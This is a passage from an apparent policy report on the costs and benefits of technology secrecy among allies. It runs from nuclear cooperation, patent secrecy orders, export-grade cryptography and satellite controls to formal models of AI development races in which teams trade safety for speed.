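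Penney led the official inquiry, which interviewed 37 people in ten days. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry blamed the second heating, which had come "too soon and too rapidly". The heating most probably burst at least one of the aluminium cans around the fuel. The exposed uranium reacted with air and gave off more heat, and further releases of Wigner energy then helped start a fire. The inquiry could not rule out that the fire began instead in a lithium-magnesium cartridge, which the pile was using to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb programme.

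By the evening of 10 October about 120 fuel channels were burning. Staff tried to push the fuel out with steel rods and then pumped in carbon dioxide, without much effect. The next morning Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, ordered water into the core, although it might have caused an explosion. The fire went out after he also shut off the fans feeding it air. The authorities destroyed milk from the surrounding countryside because it was contaminated with radioactive iodine. Later calculations put the toll at about 100 fatal cancers, but studies of the population have not found an increase.

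### Was missing information to blame?

Carl Nyerscough, a building manager at Pile 1, told the environmental organisation Bellona that the British had probably misunderstood basic aspects of the technology, and that they might have avoided this if they had known more about how the Americans worked at Hanford. He said the McMahon Act had made it impossible for them to find out.

Wigner had predicted the damage behind the annealing problem five years before construction of the British pile began, so Nuclear Engineering International goes a little too far in describing the pile as built before anyone knew about the problem. According to other accounts, the Americans warned Britain that a sudden release of stored energy could start a fire. The 1948 exchange covered reactor materials, and the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to communicate certain Restricted Data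 to other nations, on conditions. Britain seems to have had a general warning but little of the detailed operating experience, such as how quickly the energy builds up at each temperature and how to tell that a release has missed part of the core. Hanford's data would not have supplied all of this information, because its reactors were water-cooled and ran under different conditions.

The British had also considered water cooling, but rejected it because it needed a great deal of very pure water and because the reactor might run out of control if the water failed. Using the only suitable site in Britain would also have delayed the project by about two years. Air cooling avoided those problems, but it sent a strong draught through hot graphite and uranium and then up a chimney. The British were choosing between known hazards under time pressure, and more information from the Americans might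 not have changed their decision.

Haste made the problems at Windscale worse in the 1950s. To produce enough tritium for the weapon tests, managers approved fuel cartridges with smaller cooling fins, which ran hotter, and overruled staff who warned about the change. They had also lengthened the interval between anneals, which left more energy in the graphite. Windscale's own management was also at fault for how poorly it instructed the operator in charge of the anneal. David Mosey, who studied several reactor accidents, found that the operator had little written guidance beyond a memo of less than a hundred words.

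Lorna Arnold's *Windscale, 1957: Anatomy of a Nuclear Accident* is the fullest history of the fire, written after she had persuaded the government to release the official papers together. She gives most weight to the demand for tritium combined with the designers' ignorance of Wigner energy. She argues that an accident had become inevitable by October 1957 and that the government was wrong to blame the operators, but she leaves the precise cause of the fire open. The cut-off was probably a contributing cause rather than the main one, because American operating experience could have reduced the designers' ignorance but could not have relaxed the deadlines.

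American experience may have helped limit the contamination from a British reactor fire in 1957. In the late 1940s a young physicist, Terence Price, worried that burning fuel would send radioactive dust up the reactor chimneys, but senior engineers dismissed the idea of filters. John Cockcroft, the director of the Harwell research laboratory, then returned from a visit to the United States convinced that the reactors needed them. The chimneys were already going up, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and sceptics called them "Cockcroft's follies". In the 1957 fire the filters caught most of the radioactive dust, though they let through much of the iodine.

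The British government was also secretive about the accident. The atomic energy authority wanted to publish Penney's report in full, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused. He feared that publication would shake public confidence and endanger the American nuclear cooperation that Britain was about to regain. The government published a summary with the main technical findings, but Macmillan withheld the full report even from Christopher Hinton, who now ran the electricity industry and was responsible for Britain's future nuclear power stations.

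The Americans, who had stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain, also learned from Britain's accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits it with helping to inspire later studies that calculated reactor risk from combinations of small failures and human error.

### How cooperation came back

Congress relaxed the McMahon Act in stages.

| Year | What American law let allies receive |
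|---|---|
| 1946 | No fissionable material, and no information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied about international safeguards |
| 1951 | Some Restricted Data on reactors and on producing fissionable material, but nothing on weapon design |
| 1954 | Also the facts that allied forces needed for planning and training, such as a weapon's size and effects |
| 1958 | Also weapon designs, nuclear material and non-nuclear weapon parts, for a qualifying ally |

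The general ban stayed in place throughout, and the U.S. Congress's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* still prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, apart from listed exceptions. The important exception, added by the 1958 amendments, allowed an ally to receive sensitive weapon design information only if it had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified that year.

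The two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later. It allowed them to exchange classified information on defence planning, training, delivery systems, and the design and manufacture of warheads. The United States also agreed to sell Britain a submarine reactor and its fuel. A 1959 amendment allowed the two countries to trade nuclear materials such as plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium. Neither could pass what it received to a third country without permission.

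Several events had changed minds in Washington. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, a few days before the Windscale fire. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles might soon reach American cities and made duplicated effort within the alliance look wasteful. Eisenhower met Macmillan later that month and promised to ask Congress to change the law. Both men also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain's hydrogen bomb test in November then weakened the argument for secrecy, since the British had already discovered much of what the law protected.

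Britain soon stopped duplicating American warhead work and adapted an American design for its own hydrogen bomb. But the "substantial progress" rule rewarded the independent programmes that Washington generally wanted to discourage, because an ally could get help with weapons only after paying to develop them alone.

### Locks that Washington wanted others to copy

American policy on weapon locks was different. By 1960 the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft ready to take off. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured the bases with members of Congress, was alarmed to find a single American sentry guarding another country's armed planes. A sentry with a rifle could hardly have stopped an allied crew determined to use the weapons.

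Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed the permissive action link, or PAL. A warhead needs electrical signals in the right order to charge its firing system and set off its explosives. The PAL blocks those signals until somebody enters a code, which commanders release only with an authorised order. Early versions were fairly simple locks. Later ones sit deep inside the weapon, where they are hard to bypass, and disable it after too many wrong attempts. If a code has six digits and the lock allows ten guesses, a thief has a ten-in-a-million chance of opening it.

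President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. A lock on a Soviet missile would protect Americans if a rogue Soviet officer tried to launch it. Publishing the idea carried little risk, because the codes and circuits stayed secret and knowing that a warhead has a coded lock does not help anyone open it. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, but there is little public evidence that the speech prompted them.

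Sharing a safety device does not guarantee that an ally will use it. Britain gained access to American warhead designs in 1958, but the Royal Air Force kept nuclear bombs without coded locks until it retired the last of them in 1998. According to a 2007 BBC investigation, crews armed them with a key like a bicycle lock's. British commanders worried more that a coded lock would prevent a legitimate launch than about unauthorized use.

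### "Negative guidance" to France

France tested a bomb in 1960 without American help, and for most of that decade Washington hoped its programme would fail. The Nixon administration began helping the French in the early 1970s, as the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (*Foreign Policy*, 1989), which drew on interviews with officials. American law still forbade giving the French Restricted Data, so French scientists described their work and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance" because much of it steered the French away from mistakes.

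Answers to yes-or-no questions can convey a great deal. A designer with eight possible approaches, only one of which works, can find it with three well-chosen questions, because each answer halves the number left. If the alternative is to build and test each approach, those answers could save years. This seems no different from communicating the data, except that no document changes hands.

Ullman reported that US help to France covered missiles and warhead design as well as safety, and documents the US government later declassified broadly support him. France is therefore a poor example of sharing safety technology alone. But the case shows that a ban on sharing a category of data can push officials to use informal channels, which makes it harder for Congress to see what they are sharing.

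### The dilemma over Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that militants or rogue officers might seize one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. The administration also debated whether to share permissive action link (PAL) technology and decided against it.

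The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was one obstacle to helping Pakistan with locks for its nuclear weapons. It bars the United States from helping any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers, including Pakistan, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. American officials also worried that advanced locks would reveal something about American warheads. Pakistan had its own reasons for caution, since an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon, and fitting one properly could have meant showing the Americans how Pakistani warheads worked. Agnew thought that the United States should help every nuclear-armed country with locks and dismissed the legal objections.

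Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that complex nuclear safety technology is much harder for governments to transfer than simple devices, because it requires close contact between engineers. A speech was enough to share the idea of a coded lock in 1962, but sharing a modern system built into the warhead would take sustained work by people who know the weapon's design.

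American law is now somewhat less restrictive than the 1946 Act. The U.S. Code lets the President, after a formal determination, authorise officials to share Restricted Data that another nation needs to control and account for its atomic weapons and fissile material. This treats some safety information as a separate category, which the 1946 Act did not do.

### Do safer weapons encourage deployment?

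A more basic worry among critics of sharing locks is that a government confident in its locks may deploy more weapons or keep them closer to use. Later models of technology races express this worry formally. Analysts have long believed that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. With reliable locks, its generals might feel able to keep the weapons assembled and spread them among more bases. Something similar may have happened in NATO. The locks reassured Congress about weapons on allied bases, and the American stockpile in Europe grew to about 7,300 by 1971. However, the stockpile was already growing because of military plans, so the locks may have removed an objection to the growth without causing it.

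Suppose, with invented numbers, that each deployed weapon carries 1 unit of risk from unauthorised use and 0.5 units from dangers a lock does not affect, such as an authorised launch after a false alarm. A lock that prevents nine in ten unauthorised uses cuts the total from 1.5 units to 0.6. The country could then deploy up to two and a half times as many weapons before the overall risk exceeded its old level. If false alarms were the larger danger, a much smaller increase in weapons would bring the risk back to that level.

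The usual reply is that governments decide how many weapons to deploy mainly in response to their enemies, and Pakistan's record supports this. Pakistan did not have American permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but it still enlarged its arsenal and in 2011 tested a short-range missile intended for use near the battlefield. Pakistani officials say they developed their own coded locks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

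## What secrecy orders and export rules cost: patents, cryptography and satellites

The nuclear cases suggest that secrecy slowed allies down, but we can't measure by how much, because we don't know how the British programme would have gone with American drawings. Economists have come closer to measuring the harm in other fields by comparing inventions that a government kept secret with similar ones that it didn't, and scientists who lost access to foreign research with colleagues who had relied on it less. The evidence from export rules on encryption, software flaws and satellites is cruder, but it is relevant because those rules restricted allies as well as enemies.

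### American inventions under secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office froze the application, and anyone who disclosed the invention without permission risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. Applicants could not appeal. Reviewers from four government agencies read the sensitive applications. Any one reviewer could impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, and cancelled nearly all those still in force together in November 1945.

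The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study how secrecy affects invention. He left out the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. He began with applicants who had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. The table gives his estimate of how much less likely they were to patent in the field afterwards if all of their wartime applications in it had been secret rather than none.

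| Applicants | Change in 1946–50 (percentage points) | Change in 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −24.5 |
| Without government research contracts | −39.6 | −25.5 |
| With government research contracts | +11.9 (could be chance) | +2.6 (could be chance) |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −21.7 (could be chance) | −17.9 (could be chance) |

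Small applicants left the restricted fields in large numbers, and many were still absent more than a decade later. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents. But Gross thinks research itself probably fell, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet they changed their patenting less than small applicants did.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

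Gross counted citations in later patents to find out whether secrecy held back other inventors. Reviewers had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and those attract more citations anyway, so he compared the citation gap between secret and open patents across filing years. A secrecy order on a 1940 application delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while an order on a 1945 application caused almost no delay. If secrecy hadn't held back other inventors, secret patents from both years should have had a similar citation advantage over open ones.

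Among applicants without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were 6.4 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation than patents in the same field that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open, while those filed in 1940 were 6.5 points less likely. In this group, 86% of patents received a citation. The 12.9-point difference is the estimated effect of the 1940 patents' longer secrecy. The effect was mainly on citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have missed a round of improvements but not lost the ideas permanently.

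Gross found no such effect among government contractors or in the full sample. One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to suppliers and other trusted firms. If so, limited sharing avoided much of the damage. But contractors also had a government customer and other wartime advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

The orders seem to have kept information out of print. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. In 1945, the use of stems from secret patents jumped relative to stems from open patents, both in other patents and in books. This test can't show whether spies obtained the same information. It also can't show how the orders affected American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war.

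Secrecy orders could also conflict with an ally's law. National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application that an American secrecy order forbade it to pursue.

### The break in scientific exchange after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research much more broadly, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break partly from the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library. One German chemistry journal arrived in 26 days before the war and in about 500 days in 1917. Journals from allied countries were also delayed, but much less. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27.

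The share of citations that went to recent enemy research, relative to research from home, fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, so Iaria and colleagues concluded that most of them left out the newer papers because they had not seen them, not because they refused to cite them.

To measure the effect on output, they followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing those in fields that had relied on the best foreign research with those in fields that had relied on research from home. For example, work from enemy countries had made up 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research, against 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to the biologists.

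Losing access to the very best work did the most damage. When Iaria and colleagues defined leading research as the most-cited 1% of papers, the effect was about twice as large as when they used the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost the most. For scientists in fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by an amount about equal to its prewar level.

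The war disrupted universities in many other ways, but the main result held when the researchers allowed for deaths and for fighting in each country, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had moved to weapons work.

The most relevant figure for a restriction among allies is the effect of having relied on research from other countries on the same side. The estimated loss was about half as large as the loss from having relied on enemy research, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no loss or one just as large.

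### How far these results apply to AI

Gross's results are most relevant to small AI companies without government contracts, which might leave a field if the government could restrict their work without warning. However, a secrecy order withheld the patent and could stop a company from selling its invention, whereas a ban on sharing training methods with an ally would usually leave a developer free to sell access to its model. Some of the harm Gross measured came from lost income, so the results probably overstate how much a narrower restriction would hurt a developer.

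The 1914 study more closely matches the situation of an allied laboratory that can no longer see the best work. It suggests that withholding a few leading results could do more harm than withholding much more ordinary research. But the war disrupted journals, conferences and personal contacts all at once, whereas an AI developer might withhold one training method and publish others.

Neither study yields a percentage that can be applied to AI. Both measured patents and papers, so they don't show how many accidents or undetected flaws a restriction causes. Restrictions on encryption provide better evidence of those harms.

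### Export-grade cryptography

In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, including to most allies. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Exported web software typically encrypted messages with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke such a message in about eight days, using computers at his institute and elsewhere.

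Web software uses a second kind of key, often based on a system called RSA, to set up the connection. An attacker can break an RSA key by finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. Woodfield explains in *FREAK Attack* (2015) that the rules capped these keys at 512 bits in exported software. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), the government considered 512 bits strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for its own agencies to break.

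Foreigners also wrote their own encryption software. Two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, published a free library with full-strength keys. It later became OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries on the web. The export limits therefore couldn't keep strong encryption from anyone willing to look for it. But OpenSSL also included the weak modes so that it could connect to exported American products.

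When a browser contacts a secure website, it lists the kinds of encryption it supports and the server chooses one. Servers in the 1990s had to accept weak encryption or turn away many foreign visitors. The United States dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000, but many programmers and website operators left the old modes in place. The modes did no visible harm, and removing them risked cutting off users with old software.

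On 3 March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK, which allowed an attacker on the network between a vulnerable browser and a vulnerable server to force them to use export-grade encryption. By then, Threatpost reported, breaking a server's weak key cost about $100. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked the flaw at the University of Michigan, credit its discovery to Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and a team working with him.

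The Michigan researchers scanned 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trust and found that 36.7% still supported export-grade RSA, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. These included the sites of the White House and the National Security Agency. Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys* puts the share of all secure web servers at about 26% on the day of the announcement and less than 10% a week later. Most of the operators who fixed their servers that week could presumably have done so years earlier if somebody had warned them.

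Two months after FREAK, researchers announced Logjam, a related flaw affecting Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Two computers use this method to agree on a secret key over an open connection. It relies on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that a single large computation on the most common 512-bit prime was enough to threaten connections to 80% of the servers that still supported the export-grade version. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Logjam' DHE Flaw Leaves Most VPN Servers Vulnerable To Eavesdropping*. The headline refers to a larger figure, 66% of servers for virtual private networks, but that figure concerns ordinary 1024-bit keys, so it isn't a result of the export rules.

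These percentages count exposed servers, not victims. The programmers who kept the weak modes for 15 years also share the blame. American agencies presumably gained useful intelligence from weak foreign encryption in the 1990s, but its value is secret. Even so, the export limits weakened foreigners' software and later exposed Americans too, because both used the same web.

### When reporting a flaw became an export

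The United States and most of its allies belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Each member writes the agreed list into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

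The new entry defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. The drafters controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, along with the "technology" for developing it, but left the software itself off the list to try to spare ordinary researchers.

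In export law, technology includes the information a person needs to make something. The control could therefore cover reports of software flaws, because a useful report may explain exactly how to defeat a protection and often includes working code to prove the flaw is real. The version the United States proposed in May 2015 would have required licences for every country except Canada. A researcher in California might then have needed a licence to send a report to a software company in London, but not to publish the same details.

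Google told the Commerce Department that it might need tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff worked in many countries and discussed flaws every day. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the control. Researchers at such contests demonstrate unknown flaws for prizes, and the organisers report them to the manufacturers to be fixed. These are warnings and single cases, mostly from companies that opposed the rule. Nobody seems to have counted how many reports of flaws arrived late or not at all.

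The United States withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. A researcher can now share a flaw, including exploit details, with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. Information that responders need during an attack is also exempt.

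Under the revised rule, the exemption depends on who receives the information and why. A company that sells a working exploit to a spy agency can't use it. But two researchers in different countries who discuss a flaw out of curiosity may not qualify either, if neither is helping to repair it. The correction also took four years, although security researchers had pointed out the problem early on.

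### Satellites without American parts

American satellite controls grew out of an accident investigation. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after launch, destroying the communications satellite Intelsat 708. The satellite's American manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, led a review of the failure, partly because insurers wanted to know whether the rocket was safe to use again. The review's findings reached the Chinese without a State Department licence. A congressional committee concluded that they could help China build more reliable missiles, since missiles and space rockets use similar guidance. Safety findings can therefore be militarily useful, which is the strongest reason not to exempt them all from controls automatically.

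Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999. This put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules. Congress was worried mainly about China, but the regulations also applied to allies. A European manufacturer needed approval to buy an American component and to discuss its technical details with the supplier. Even a small controlled part gave the United States a say over where the finished satellite could go. Insurers in London, who covered many of the world's launches, also found it harder to get the technical data they needed to judge the risk of failure.

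The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite that it advertised as "ITAR-free". It replaced the controlled American parts so that customers could use cheaper Chinese rockets without American permission. China launched two such satellites, Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets but gave a European competitor a reason to supply the satellites instead.

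The substitution was less complete than advertised. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space acknowledged that some parts fell under the American arms rules after all, and blamed its American suppliers for misclassifying them.

How much business American firms lost is uncertain. According to a widely repeated estimate from an industry association, American firms' share of the world market fell from about 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. Another industry series, based on manufacturing revenue, shows a smaller fall, from roughly 63% in the late 1990s to about 42% several years later. The figure depends on whether it is based on orders or revenue and whether it includes government satellites, which governments usually buy from domestic firms.

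Neither series isolates the effect of the rules. Demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications crash of 2000–2001, and after that a few large orders could shift the percentages. European manufacturers were also merging and improving, with government support. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. The companies had reason to report a high figure, though they also knew best why customers had gone elsewhere.

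Congress allowed the government to relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained. Congress could have set up nearly the same arrangement in 1999 by restricting exports to China without treating allied manufacturers in much the same way.

### The AUKUS exemption

The United States went further for Britain and Australia in 2024. The three countries had formed AUKUS in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology together, including AI. Ordinary arms licensing threatened to slow the work, because engineers could need approval for each new exchange of technical data.

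Since 1 September 2024, an ITAR exemption has let approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia trade most military goods and technical data without individual licences. American participants must register with the State Department, and British and Australian ones must join a list of authorised users. The exemption does not allow them to pass the technology to a fourth country.

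The State Department also published a list of excluded technologies that still need licences. It includes long-range missile technology, stealth, some countermeasures, nuclear weapons, naval nuclear propulsion, and certain source code and manufacturing know-how. The department set itself licensing deadlines of 30 days for government-to-government projects and 45 days for others. Critics in industry and Congress objected that the list included technologies the partners had agreed to develop together. The exemption probably does more to reduce routine paperwork than to open up the most sensitive research.

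To qualify, Britain and Australia had to convince the US government that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Australia created new offences for supplying controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia, much like the American deemed-export rule. It exempted citizens of about 25 friendly countries, as well as fundamental research. Australian scientists had warned that the law would make it harder to work with colleagues from outside AUKUS, so exchange within AUKUS became easier partly by making exchange with other countries harder.

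The Australian government expected the changes to remove about 900 of its own export permits a year, covering trade worth A$5 billion, and to free more than 70% of American arms exports to Australia from licensing. These are forecasts of eligible trade, and companies may still apply for licences if they are unsure whether the exemption covers them. By 2026 there was little public evidence on how much time the exemption had saved, whether it had produced new joint research, or whether more technology had leaked. The exemption applies only to military technology, so it does not settle whether a British or Australian laboratory can receive the weights of a commercial AI model.

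## What models of technology races say about secrecy, 2013–2026

Researchers have also studied secrecy with formal models in which teams race to build a dangerous technology and choose how careful to be. These models can help researchers work out what would have to be true for secrecy to make a race safer, but they are far too simple to predict how likely a disaster is.

A developer might tell an ally how far ahead it is, how to build a model or how to make one safe. These disclosures can have opposite effects on a race, so it helps to consider them separately.

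### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models build on it.

Each team has a capability *c*, which is its skill at building AI and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

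A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a payoff just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

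*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If the gap *Δ* is larger than the enmity *e*, it chooses total safety. Otherwise it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *Δ*/*e*. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the laggard's is 0.8 and the enmity is 0.8. The gap in capability is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The laggard chooses a safety level of 0.05, which ties their scores at 0.75. It could win by choosing a lower level, but its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 it expects from letting the leader win. If the laggard's capability were only 0.2, the leader could choose total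 safety.

Knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger because two strong teams that discover they are close will both take fewer safety precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team wins only when both teams are weak, which is less likely when capabilities vary widely. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and averages over all the capabilities they might have.

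| Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The paper's best-known conclusion, that more information makes a race more dangerous, depends on the enmity between teams. Complete ignorance is the safest case, but a developer will almost inevitably learn something about its own abilities. Sharing that knowledge then tends to reduce the risk between friendly teams but increase it between bitter rivals. Under the paper's formulas, with enmity at 0.1, open capabilities are safer unless *μ* is above about 4, when the risk is only 2–3% either way.

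The 39% in the table looks high for two teams that barely care which of them wins. It arises because no team can see whether its rival is weak and reckless. The weakest possible teams cut corners to have any chance of winning, slightly stronger teams cut corners to avoid losing to them, and so on up the scale. If the teams didn't care at all who won, both could choose total safety, so the exact figure is sensitive to small changes in how much they care. But the underlying problem of not knowing whether a partner is desperate seems realistic.

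### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. With scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. Decisiveness is probably low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher when engineers are refining a known method.

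In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness about capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. With openness, some teams learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, while others learn that they are close. When luck matters a great deal, even close teams gain little from cutting corners, so the calming effect of openness is larger.

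Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented the race. This is plausible, but they chose their historical cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it, and this example concerns the size of an arsenal rather than the care taken with it.

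In both models, teams either have the information or don't, and they cannot choose to disclose it, lie about it or earn trust by sharing it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Sharing how to build a model

Sharing training methods increases the recipient's capability as well as its knowledge of the race, which narrows the capability gap in Armstrong's model. If the leader in the earlier example taught its rival enough to reduce the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 75%.

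However, sharing discoveries may also reduce enmity, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend it. Since the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, sharing lowers the risk only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. In this example the gap falls by three-quarters, so enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 to bring the risk back to zero.

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception. In their model, two states race over many rounds and may learn more about the technology in each one. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest of three knowledge levels, deployment is completely safe. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

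In this model, a laggard may be too far behind to compete safely but close enough to win by gambling. Helping it catch up can make the race safer, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better, and so takes fewer risks. This requires high enmity and a laggard whose early technology already has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise, the laggard would not have gambled, and helping it catch up adds a second competitor.

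At very low enmity, neither side deploys anything until it is safe. Suppose the cautious version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each deployment of an early version has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. For some rates of progress, both sides then wait if enmity is 0.16 or less. Sharing training methods between two such allies would not change the risk of early deployment.

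A leader might also trade its knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another draft, models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear help to countries that give up the bomb. A cash payment is less reliable, because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

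When the prizes are large, this bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, because a laggard that is too far behind has nothing to threaten the leader with. The American "substantial progress" rule of 1958 similarly rewarded Britain. The bargain can sometimes survive even when neither side can fully check on the other.

### When a safety technique makes racers bolder

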